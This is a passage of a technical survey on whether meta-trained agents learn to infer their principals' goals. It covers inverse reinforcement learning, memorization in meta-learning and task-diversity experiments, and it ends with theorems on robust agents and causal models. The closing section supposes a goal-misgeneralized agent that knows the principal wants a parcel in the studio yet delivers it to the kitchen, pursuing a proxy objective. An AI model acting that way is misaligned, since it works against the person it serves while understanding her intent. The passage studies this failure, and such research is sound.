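With few demonstrations, improving the learner's own policy helped more than improving the teacher. A variant of the learner that also cloned the teacher's actions still reached 52.5% of the goals, but it inferred the teacher's goal only 2.3% of the time, about chance for 35 goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues explain that cloning changed the action probabilities the learner used as its likelihood when inferring goals.

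These learners had an advantage that an agent working for people would lack. Teacher and learner had the same kind of arm and the same training algorithm, so the learner's policy was a reasonable stand-in for the teacher's. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that the learner had no model of the teacher. A person may move the green block because it is nearest to her hand, but an agent accustomed to teachers would conclude that she was trying to keep green away from red.

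### Behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

Watching a principal for longer does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of her behaviour, including all her habits, is not enough. Suppose an observer knows a person's policy $\pi$, meaning exactly what she would do in every situation. The observer wants to split $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which describes what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. A split fits if $p(R)=\pi$.

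Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Three extreme explanations fit any behaviour at all:

- She wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, including her mistakes.
- She hates everything she does and unfailingly chooses the worst option.

More generally, if $(p,R)$ fits, so does $(-p,-R)$, where the planner $-p$ does the opposite of what the reward recommends. If someone walks to the archive, an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether she wants to be there, or wants to avoid it and does the opposite of what she wants.

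When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any pair that fits can generate $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. A program can build each of the three extreme explanations from $\pi$ in a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. The reversed pair needs only a couple of minus signs more than the original. Simplicity therefore does not rule out the extreme explanations or distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

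They also conjecture, with qualitative arguments in support, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the extreme ones. It has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. The result also requires a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen explanation a very short program.

Their conclusion is that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. In Bayesian terms,

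$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and the likelihood is undefined until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior over planners.

### Models that are nearly right

Any system that infers goals from behaviour must therefore assume something about planners, and no assumption will be exactly right for people. Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate how much a wrong assumption can matter in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

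One common model assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means less random behaviour. An observer that uses the wrong $\beta$ can still recover a reward that ranks policies correctly if it sees enough of the principal's behaviour, even when she is more erratic than the observer assumes.

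Other errors are more dangerous. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the principal discounts future rewards, or about how the environment responds to actions, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. Under the standard noisy models, a tiny change in the observed policy can correspond to a reward almost as far from the original as possible. For example, a principal who barely prefers the archive and one who barely prefers the studio act almost alike, even though they rank the two in opposite order.

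The discount rate matters because an observer can add certain terms to a reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. With discount rate $\gamma$, these terms have the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $s'$ is the state after $s$. Suppose the observer assumes a rate of 0.99 and adds such a term, with $\Phi$ equal to 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Its predictions stay the same, but if the principal's rate is 0.98, the term leaves a bonus of $(0.99-0.98)\times 1{,}000 = 10$ for each step that ends in the kitchen. If the goal room is worth 1, anyone who planned with this reward at the principal's rate would go to the kitchen.

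These results describe the worst case and do not show how often such errors occur. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them. An office with ten rooms restricts the rewards in this way, since nobody there would assign the kitchen a reward of 1,000. But the principal who walks east first shows that a badly wrong model can mislead an agent even when it is choosing between only two goals.

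According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers try to reduce such errors by adding detail to their models of behaviour by hand or by learning those models from data. Meta-training on principals whose goals the designer knows is one way to do the latter.

### When the designer knows the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour. A meta-trained agent also receives reward under $R_g$, and the designer knows $g$. An agent that interpreted principals as hating the rooms they walk to would deliver every parcel to the wrong place and lose reward. Training therefore rules out the reversed explanation without any appeal to simplicity. In effect, the training principals supply the missing prior over planners, in which each planner's probability is its share of the training distribution.

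So the impossibility result does not show that a goal-inferring agent must fail with principals like those in training. It still matters in two ways. First, somebody has to know what the training principals wanted. A designer who writes principals as programs can also write their goals. For human principals, the designer must assign the goals or ask people what they wanted, and these labels bring normative assumptions back in. Second, if a planner never appears in training, no reward links its behaviour to a goal, so the agent's interpretation of a principal with that planner depends on how the network happens to generalize.

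Skalse and Abate's results apply most directly to designs like Xu and colleagues', which train the reward network to make demonstrations likely. That objective doesn't compare the inferred reward with the true one, so training doesn't correct errors that leave the demonstrations just as likely. An agent scored on the true goal would lose reward for such an error whenever the error mattered in training. But Skalse and Abate's results suggest that a new principal who differs only slightly from those met in training may still mislead this agent badly.

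In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper in a small grid with a wall and four coloured goals. It had to help four types of agent, each seeking a different goal by the shortest route. The helper watched an agent's first four steps in each of four layouts. In a fifth layout, it decided whether to open a shortcut through the wall. Opening the shortcut carried a penalty, and the helper earned a reward when the agent reached its goal.

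In the version with no separate pre-training, the helper was not told the agents' goals, but its internal representation still grouped the agents by goal. The helper's average return was −4.66, compared with −4.82 for a helper that could not watch the agents and −4.48 for one that was told the goal. Keurulainen and colleagues conclude that abilities similar to inverse reinforcement learning arise spontaneously from meta-learning.

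But a helper that only recognized which of four known types it was watching would earn the same reward. Every agent took the shortest route, and the researchers measured performance on the last part of training, so the helper never met an agent with another habit. An agent that wandered or avoided walking beside walls would have distinguished this helper from one that inferred goals.

### Principals held out of training

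Some recent experiments test agents on principals left out of training. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) measures how often a model identifies an agent's goal after seeing part or all of its path. The table compares a structured model with two baselines that read the context without that structure, one of which was trained with extra supervision.

| Model | Half the path, standard test | Half the path, new agents | Full path, standard test | Full path, new agents |
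|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 36.32% | 36.11% | 55.56% | 56.88% |
| Context baseline | 31.53% | 28.75% | 45.76% | 43.33% |
| Context baseline, extra supervision | 31.53% | 27.50% | 47.92% | 42.78% |

The structured model did about as well with new agents as on the standard test, while the baselines lost two to five percentage points. This suggests that the baselines relied partly on knowledge of particular agents, and that a model's design can reduce this dependence. But all the models made many mistakes even on the standard test, so unfamiliar agents account for only a small part of the error. The new agents also planned like the old ones, which makes this a much weaker test than one with agents that choose their routes differently.

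*AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants for a building game with each of eight models of human players, then tested every assistant with all eight. The worst assistants had trained with players modelled as rational or as rational with some random noise. The best had trained with piKL models, which combine planning with imitation of recorded human play. They completed more of the target structure and saved the player more actions. An assistant that has met only near-optimal builders learns the wrong likelihood for people who build in other ways. All the players in this comparison were simulated, so the best assistants may have trained with players that resembled the other models most.

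Principals can also have goals that are new to the agent, which tests its prior. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a user study comparing robots that help people with physical tasks, including CASPER, which infers goals using a library of skills. CASPER often inferred the wrong task, and users had to override it until it found the right one. In an unfamiliar scene it took even longer, because it kept trying to infer the user's goal but could not add new goals to its library, which in effect gave them a prior of zero.

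An agent with an open list of goals avoids that problem but has a harder task. In simulations from *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot did not know which goals were possible. Small language models guessed the right goal first 56.38% of the time and had it among their top three guesses 87.30% of the time. On average, they first guessed correctly 41% of the way through the task and made their last wrong guess 60% of the way through. A system that also asked questions, about two per task on average, predicted goals more accurately and made fewer mistakes. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has an agent keep an explicit record of a person's likely goals during a conversation and remove those that no longer fit.

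The office agent could have distinguished the studio from the archive by asking one question. But it also has to interpret the answer, and it learns how people answer from the principals it met in training. If they always said exactly what they wanted, the agent may take a polite principal's "anywhere is fine" literally.

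## How much variety makes an agent use the evidence about its goal

An agent can misread its principal only if it pays attention to the principal, and meta-training does not guarantee that it will. If the surroundings reveal what to do, or if the right thing to do is always the same, the agent can earn full reward while ignoring every demonstration, reward and instruction in its context. Designers try to prevent this by varying the training tasks. Experiments show roughly how much variety is enough in simple cases, and that the kind of variety matters as much as the amount.

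### Tasks that one function can solve

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call this failure memorization in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. In their setting, a model receives a few worked examples $\mathcal D$ of a task and must predict an answer $\hat y^*$ for a new input $x^*$. For a goal-inferring agent, $\mathcal D$ corresponds to the context, $x^*$ to the current state and $\hat y^*$ to the action.

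If one fixed function gives the right answer on every training task, the model can learn that function and never look at the examples. Memorization is complete when

$$I(\hat y^*;\mathcal D\mid x^*,\theta)=0.$$

The left side is the mutual information between the model's answer and the examples, given the input and the weights $\theta$. It is zero when, once the input and the weights are known, the examples don't help predict the model's answer. This is harmless if the input alone determines the right answer in new tasks too, but harmful if the examples carry a lot of information about the right answer, so that $I(y^*;\mathcal D\mid x^*)$ is large, and the model uses little or none of it.

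Their main example is a model that must predict, from a greyscale picture, how far an object on a table is turned from its standard orientation. Nobody can know the standard orientation of an unfamiliar object without examples. But there were only 50 training objects, so a network could memorize their standard orientations, recognize the object in the picture and answer without using the examples.

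Yin and colleagues tested how well two kinds of meta-learner predicted the orientation of 15 new objects. MAML learns starting weights that a few small adjustments can fit to a new task, and a conditional neural process (CNP) compresses the examples into a summary that the rest of the network uses. MAML's mean squared error was 5.39 and the CNP's was 8.48. Orientations run from 0 to 10. If they are spread evenly, always guessing the middle gives an error of about 8.33, so the CNP did no better on new objects than a guess that ignores the examples.

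The models that memorized had lower training error than the models that used the examples, so a designer who kept the model with the best training score would have kept one that memorized.

Something similar could happen to the office agent. Suppose it trains in many buildings, and the carpet's colour usually indicates which room the principal wants. Following a misleading carpet lowers the agent's score as much as misreading a demonstration. An agent that would misread 3% of demonstrations, as before, therefore scores better by ignoring its principal and following the carpet if the carpet is right more than 97% of the time.

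### Tasks that conflict

Yin and colleagues call a set of tasks *mutually exclusive* if no single function can solve all of them. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) illustrates this with two tasks. In one, the model must answer 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and in the other the labels are swapped. The picture alone doesn't determine the answer, so the model has to look at the examples.

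Ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating pictures while keeping their labels, does not create this kind of conflict. It produces more inputs for the same function. Rajendran and colleagues instead keep the input and change the label, using a random key $\epsilon$ that applies to both the examples and the new question. If the key can be recovered from the input and the changed label together, then

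$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\epsilon),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, and $Y'$ is the changed label. The model can remove the added uncertainty only by working out the key from the examples. In the office, the goal plays the part of the key. If all ten rooms are equally likely in every building, the agent needs $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, from its principal, and no carpet can supply them.

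They tested this on Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model sees one labelled picture from each of five categories and then classifies a new picture. Guessing gets 20% right. With fixed groups of categories and fixed labels, MAML reached 30.2% on new categories. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 42.7%, and also mixing the groups to create new combinations of categories raised it to 46.0%. So most of the gain came from giving the same pictures conflicting labels.

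Conflict is not always necessary. With enough varied data, a model may learn to use the examples even though it could get by without them. On Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters, the same method reached 98.1% without shuffling, and shuffling added less than one point. Chance also plays a part. In the Mini-ImageNet runs without shuffling, which differed only in their random seed, some models ignored the examples, while others used them on the training tasks but still did badly on new ones.

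Some problems do not allow shuffling. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that suggests medicines from a patient's symptoms and medical history. Each patient is a task, and a system that memorizes its training patients can neglect the history. Nobody can fix this by pairing symptoms with medicines at random. For such cases they add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{prediction error}+\beta\,D_{\rm KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big).$$

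The weights $\theta$ here are random, with a learned distribution $q$, and the second term measures how far $q$ is from a fixed, uninformative distribution $r$, which penalizes every bit the weights store. The penalty applies only to the weights that could produce an answer from the input alone, not to those that process the examples, so it discourages the model from storing 50 orientations but not from reading the examples. If $\beta$ is too small, the model memorizes, and if it is too large, the model can't store enough to do the task at all.

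On the 15 new objects, the penalty cut MAML's error from 5.39 to 2.26 and the CNP's from 8.48 to 2.89. Ordinary regularization of all the weights left the CNP's error at 6.86 or worse. On a version of Omniglot with 20 categories and fixed labels, the penalty raised MAML's accuracy from 7.8%, barely above chance, to 83.3%. MAML's gain on the orientation task is partly due to a weak baseline, though. Rajendran and colleagues found that the original MAML had too much ordinary regularization. Removing it lowered the error to 3.74, and adding random shifts to the labels lowered it to 2.34, about as low as with the penalty.

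Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, instead reward the model for ending up with different internal parameters for different tasks. That makes the model respond to the examples, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Rajendran and colleagues call this *learner overfitting*, meaning that the model uses the examples correctly on training tasks but not on new ones. The agents that followed an anti-expert or misread a new principal's habits had this kind of fault, since they did use their context.

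### Picking a known task or working out a new one

An agent may also use its context only to decide which of its training goals it is facing. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measures how many training tasks a model needs before it does more than this. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It sees up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise, and predicts $y$ for the next $x$. This is close to inferring a simple goal from rewards. If $x$ describes a state by eight features and $y$ is the reward there, then each number in $w$ is how much the principal values one feature.

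The researchers drew $M$ vectors from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, trained the model only on those, and tested it on new vectors from the same distribution. Two rules serve as standards. The memorizing rule compares the examples with each of the $M$ training vectors and averages the vectors, weighted by how well they fit. It has the lowest possible training error. Ridge regression allows for every vector in the distribution and estimates

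$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. It is the best possible rule for new vectors.

A case where the task is a single number, $w$, shows how differently they behave. Suppose the only training tasks were $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and the new task is $w=0.3$. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. For simplicity, each example has $x=1$ and happens to give exactly $y=0.3$.

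| Examples seen | Memorizing rule's estimate | Ridge regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The memorizing rule uses all the evidence, and more evidence makes it surer of a wrong answer, because 0.3 was never on its list.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer behaved like the memorizing rule. Above that, it began to do better than the rule on new vectors. A second threshold lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Below it, training on more data for the same vectors moved the model towards memorizing, while above it, more data moved the model towards ridge regression, even though the memorizing rule would have given a lower training error. At 32,768 vectors, the model did not settle into memorizing even after training on nearly 4,000 sequences from each one.

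The number of training vectors a model needs before it learns a general rule depends on the model and the problem. For a smaller transformer, this threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors, and making the model wider or deeper raised it. Ordinary regularization lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. The threshold grew only roughly in proportion to the number of features, from about 16,000 vectors with 8 features to 65,000 with 32, although the space of possible vectors grows exponentially. So a model can learn a general rule without training goals that densely cover the space of goals, which supports the case for meta-training.

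However, the new vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors. When Raventós and colleagues drew the training vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the model instead learned the rule suited to that distribution. The model had generalized from the training tasks to the family they came from, but the experiment does not show that it would do well on tasks from another family.

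### Whether the general rule lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in three settings, including regression and a game of guessing what an urn contains from the balls drawn. They argue that the memorizing rule fits the training data better but is more complex because it stores every task, so the general rule has an advantage early in training and when there are many tasks. With intermediate numbers of tasks, their models first learned the general rule, then shifted to memorizing with further training. The time before this shift grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

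Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive this from the properties of the data. Each document in their model consists of $T$ symbols drawn from one of $D$ topics, where a topic is a set of probabilities for $K$ symbols. The general rule counts the symbols so far and predicts symbol $a$ with probability $(C_a+1)/(t+K)$, where $C_a$ is its count after $t$ symbols. The amount of data needed to learn this rule does not depend on $D$. The specialized rule has to store all the topics, and with $N$ training documents a learner that makes the best use of the data falls short of it by about

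$$\frac{DK}{2NT}.$$

With 32 symbols, 512 topics and 128 symbols per document, the learner gets within 0.05 of the specialized rule's loss after about 1,280 documents. With ten times as many topics, it needs ten times as many documents. Transformers trained on such data learned the general rule first, then switched to the specialized one on about the predicted scale. In this theory, more topics only postpone this switch, and any sufficiently capable model specializes if it gets enough data about a fixed list of topics.

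The theory conflicts with what Raventós and colleagues saw above their threshold. They trained small models for four times as long and the threshold did not move. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also reports a clear threshold above which transformers never leave ridge regression, although its own theory predicts that they eventually should. The paper does not settle why. The models may have been too small to memorize so many tasks, may not have trained for long enough, or may have lost the ability to change late in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that, in its setting, models never start memorizing when there are more than about 7,000 tasks. It also found that with more than about 256 tasks, the model memorized only some of them, so a model can treat a few familiar tasks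 as special and handle the rest with the general rule.

In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new data rises over the course of training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. The disagreement about very long training matters less to a designer who can generate goals by program, because drawing a new goal for every episode leaves the agent no repeating list to memorize. The risk of memorization is greater when people supply a limited number of goals and the developer trains on them repeatedly.

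### Ten thousand bodies and one reward

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes two meanings that researchers give "task diversity", the number of tasks from one family and the number of different families. The regression experiments count tasks within one family. An agent's tasks vary in more than one way, and Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, varied two of these separately. They describe a task as a pair $(c_d, c_r)$, where $c_d$ is the environment, which determines how the world responds to actions, and $c_r$ is the goal, which determines the reward. They separate the two because simulators and language models are making new environments easier to create, but it is hard to foresee every goal that someone may want an agent to pursue.

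Their first test, ColorGrid, is a square grid in which each cell has a hidden reward, and the agent should find the best cell and stay there. A hidden rule also scrambles the cell labels the agent sees, so its apparent position jumps when it moves to the next cell. The agent has to learn both the scrambling and the rewards by moving around. On a 9-by-9 grid, with six episodes to adapt, a variant of RL² improved as it trained on more environments or more reward functions. But its scores on new tasks approached its training scores only when it had trained on many of both.

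Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that this test puts meta-reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, because the agents learned from recordings of random movement. In the next two tests, the agents collected their own experience.

In Wind, an agent on a flat plane starts at the centre of a circle and looks for a hidden goal on the circle's edge while an unknown wind pushes it. Training used 80 winds and 80 goals, but no goal was ever in the upper-left quarter. At each step the agent observes a reward of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the goal, and it gets a bonus of 1 once it arrives. The agent should therefore be able to use the rewards to find a goal in the missing quarter. For example, if the goal is in the middle of that quarter and the agent walks to the middle of the upper-right quarter instead, its reward per step falls from 0.37 to 0.24. The conventional meta-trained agent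 did well on goals in the three training quarters, but on goals in the missing quarter it did much worse than the alternative that Grigsby and colleagues propose.

The third test almost completely separates the two kinds of variety. The agent controls a two-legged walker, and it trained on 10,000 bodies with different torsos, feet, joint ranges, motors and ground friction. The reward was always for walking forward upright at 1 metre per second or more. The researchers then gave the agent new bodies and six different rewards.

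The agent walked well in the new bodies, so it had learned to generalize across environments. It failed on the rewards for walking backward, crouching and walking in a crouch, although it observed these rewards at every step. The reward for walking backward is zero for walking forward at 1 metre per second and about half its maximum for standing still, so an agent that responded to its rewards at all could have done better by stopping. It did well on the reward for standing, but that is the walking reward without the requirement to move, so an agent that just kept walking would also do well on it.

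The variety in training explains this result. The agent met a new body in nearly every task, so it had to work out from experience how its body responded. The goal never changed, so its past rewards gave it no new information about what to do. It could ignore them as evidence about the goal without performing worse, and training on many more bodies would not have changed that.

It isn't clear that the penalty from Yin and colleagues would help here either. It works because storing many answers in the weights takes more information than reading them from examples. But a single goal like "always walk forward" probably takes less information to store than a rule for working out what to do for each new reward. If so, the penalty would favour the fixed goal. The trade-off that Wurgaft and colleagues describe suggests the same, since memorizing becomes a disadvantage only when there are many goals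 to memorize.

Grigsby and colleagues report the agents' scores but not what the agents did instead of following the new rewards. An agent that kept walking forward would be a clear case of goal misgeneralization, while one that fell over would have lost its ability. The good scores on standing and walking make goal misgeneralization more likely but don't prove it.

### Fitting the reward outside the policy

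Their alternative removes the step in which the network learns to read rewards. It builds on *behaviour foundation models*, which learn to pursue many goals without any reward from the designer:

1. Learn features $\phi(s)$, a list of numbers that describes each state.
2. Draw a vector $z$, treat $\phi(s)\cdot z$ as the reward, and train a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ to collect as much of it as possible. Repeat this for many different $z$.
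3. At test time, record the states visited and the rewards received, and find the vector that fits them best, $z^{*}=\arg\min_z\sum_i\big(r_i-\phi(s_i)\cdot z\big)^2$.
4. Act with $\pi(a\mid s,z^{*})$ and keep updating the estimate as rewards arrive.

The policy's weights hold the skills for pursuing whatever $z$ they receive, and the designers wrote the formula that infers $z$. In practice the method estimates $z$ by Bayesian linear regression, whose central estimate is the ridge formula above. Transformers learned to use that formula only after training on thousands of tasks, but here it is built in. Step 2 also supplies a wide variety of goals without anyone writing reward functions for them.

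Earlier models of this kind had the opposite weakness. They adapted to new rewards in a fixed environment, but their performance in ColorGrid collapsed once training included several environments, because they could not identify which one they were in. The researchers therefore added a network that estimates the environment from recent experience. On a simulated humanoid robot in varying wind and gravity, the addition cut the error in following recorded motions from 132.7 to 121.5, close to the 117.2 for a model trained without the variation.

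The combined system, MetaBFM, also trains on the designer's rewards and on a bonus for exploring, and two numbers set at test time determine how it behaves. In its reward-following mode, it acts like a conventional meta-trained agent. In its fitting mode, it estimates $z$ as above, and it adapted to Wind goals in the missing quarter and to the walker's three unfamiliar rewards.

The agent adapted slowly, though. In Wind, it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, compared with three episodes per task in training. On the walker's original reward, the fitting mode performed noticeably worse than the reward-following mode. Someone also has to choose the mode, which may require trial tasks that resemble the real ones.

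The method also failed on MetaWorld, a set of 50 tasks for a robot arm, such as opening doors and pressing buttons. MetaBFM trained on 45 of them and matched the conventional agent on those. On the other five, its success rate stayed near zero when it fitted the reward, and its reward-following mode failed too. The researchers tried several settings for how quickly it commits to an estimate of $z$, and none helped.

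To test whether the agent had failed because it could not read the reward, they gave all 50 environments a new, simpler reward for moving the gripper to a hidden point. They chose only points near places the arm had visited while exploring. The agent kept improving over many episodes in the fitting mode but stayed near chance in the reward-following mode. So the agent could infer a new goal when the goal needed only movements it had practised. It probably failed the five tasks because it lacked the necessary skills or because its features could not express those rewards, although one training run isn't enough to tell which. If skills were the problem, the agent failed because it lacked ability, not because it had a proxy goal.

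The reward-following mode's failure on the simple reward is more informative, because this mode had trained on 45 tasks with 100 variations each and still did not follow a different type of reward that it could see. That is much more goal variety than the walker's single reward provided, but all of it was within manipulation tasks. Forty-five task types may be few by the standard of the regression experiments, and the network could have learned to recognize which task it was facing instead of following the reward.

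### What has to vary

An agent has reason to use evidence in its context about its environment, goal or principal only if the one in question varies in training and the current state does not already reveal it. The walker learned to identify its body because bodies varied, but it had no reason to identify its goal. Expert dropout worked similarly, since MEDAL-ADR had to remember the order of the spheres only because its expert sometimes disappeared.

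Varied environments therefore cannot replace varied goals, and varying both doesn't help if each environment always comes with the same goal. If the principals in each building always wanted the same room, the office agent could train on a thousand goals in a thousand buildings and still have no reason to watch its principal. Designers can avoid this by giving the same environment to principals with different goals, which is the office version of shuffling labels. In ColorGrid, Grigsby and colleagues could combine any scrambling of the cells with any set of rewards because a program generated both. People's goals are harder to reassign because what someone wants done in a room depends on what kind of room it is.

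The range of training goals matters as well as their number. Training on eighty goals in three quarters of a circle did not prepare the agent in Wind for goals in the remaining quarter, and doubling the number in the same three quarters would have given it no new incentive to go there. A designer can use Raventós and colleagues' thresholds to estimate roughly how many samples a model needs to learn a family of goals, but somebody still has to choose a family wide enough to include what people will ask for.

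Fitting the reward with a formula relaxes this requirement for goals, but only if the context contains numerical rewards. A principal who walks to a room or says "the usual place" gives no numbers, so the agent still depends on how well its model of principals fits the new principal.

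## Whether variety can force the agent to infer intent

MEDAL-ADR never trained with a partner that was wrong, and the simulated walker only ever had to walk forward. A defender of meta-training can answer that this training was too narrow, and that with enough wrong partners and new rewards, following and walking forward would no longer work.

The strongest version of this reply covers all proxies at once. Suppose that for every inference rule other than intent inference, training includes some case where that rule loses more reward than training tolerates. For example, following the expert fails when the agent is paired with an anti-expert, and copying fails when the demonstrator is clumsy. Then training would accept only intent inference. Critics could no longer claim that several inference rules earn the same score, and the learner's biases would no longer decide between them.

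The reasoning is valid, but nobody can list every proxy and check that each one fails somewhere. The reply therefore needs a general reason why an agent that does well across enough variety must have understood what underlies that variety. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems that seem to provide such a reason.

### What an agent must know to do well everywhere

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision in a world of connected variables, some of them hidden from it. A utility function scores the decision. A *causal model* of this world specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, so it predicts the effect of interfering with a variable. In the theorem, the world can undergo a shift, which changes the value of one or more variables, for instance by fixing or flipping them, or makes several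 such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent learns which shift has happened and chooses a policy for the changed world. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under every such shift, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. They also prove the converse, that someone who has the causal model can find good policies under all these shifts.

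The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent in a simulated world decides whether to take an umbrella before it can see the weather, and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The experimenter tells it that she will force rain with probability $q$ and otherwise just bring clouds. If clouds lead to rain with probability $p$, the total chance of rain is $q+(1-q)p$, and an ideal agent takes the umbrella once this passes one half. If the agent switches at $q=0.375$, then

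$$p=\frac{0.5-0.375}{1-0.375}=0.2.$$

The experimenter has learned how clouds cause rain just by watching whether the agent takes an umbrella. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 might switch when the chance of rain is anywhere between 47.5% and 52.5%, and her estimate of $p$ would then lie between 16% and 24%.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that its utility depends on. This suits classifying pictures better than delivering parcels, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment.
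- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The utility function is known and does not change.
- Regret is low under all mixtures of shifts to all the environment's variables.

It also holds only for "almost all" tasks, since in a few finely balanced ones a variable can affect the outcome without changing the average outcome.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to notice changes with their own senses, whereas the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem is told about them directly. Richens and Everitt have a good answer to this, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the message. The harder task therefore requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. The post also objects that the theorem concerns behaviour and does not show that the agent contains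 a separate part that works as a model. That matters little for goal inference, because a designer can accept any inner workings that lead the agent to serve its principals.

A second theorem covers agents that act over many steps and accept many goals. In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability that the best agent would. When it has to choose between two sequences, its first move shows which one it is more likely to complete. From such choices, an observer can work out the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

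$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof needs only $n$ well-chosen goals, which helps the defenders because it suggests that a modest set of tasks can demand general knowledge. But the bound is loose for rare events. With $n=51$ and $\delta=0.1$, it allows an error of about 0.11 for an event with a probability of 50% and 0.021 for an event with a probability of 1%, which is about twice the probability itself. An agent this capable may therefore act as if the rare event never happened. Richens and colleagues point out that there can always be unlikely transitions that an imperfect agent need not learn.

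### Whether that knowledge includes the principal's intent

The first theorem applies to the office agent if the principal's wish counts as one of the variables. Her wish, thirst and phone calls all affect where she walks. The agent sees the walk and chooses a room, and its utility depends on whether the room matches the wish. Richens and Everitt discuss a task of the same form, in which a label causes the features of a picture and the agent guesses the label from the features. An agent with low regret under every shift must also do well when thirst sends half of the principals to the kitchen. The rule "go where she goes" would fail there, so the agent must have learned how wishes and thirst produce walks, and to this extent the theorem covers intent.

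However, Richens and Everitt's result assumes an agent that already does well under every shift, and does not show that training on many shifts produces such an agent. If every principal in training walks straight to the room she wants, the data are equally consistent with a reward that depends on what she wants and one that depends on where she walks. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. For example, knowing how often labels and features occur together does not generally reveal which causes which.

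If training never separates intent from behaviour, the theorem counts against the defenders' argument. Doing well under all the shifts requires knowledge that the training data do not contain, so no training method can guarantee that the agent will do well. The agent might still learn to infer intent because of its biases, but the variety in training would not force it to.

The theorem also holds whichever aim the agent has. Suppose the office agent sees only the start of each walk, and has learned to end up wherever the principal ends up. If it does this with low regret under every shift, it meets the theorem's conditions with its proxy as the utility, so it too must have a causal model of her walks and the wishes behind them. It might know that she wants the parcel in the studio, predict that a phone call will keep her in the kitchen, and take the parcel to the kitchen. Hubinger and colleagues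 drew this distinction between modelling an objective and pursuing it.

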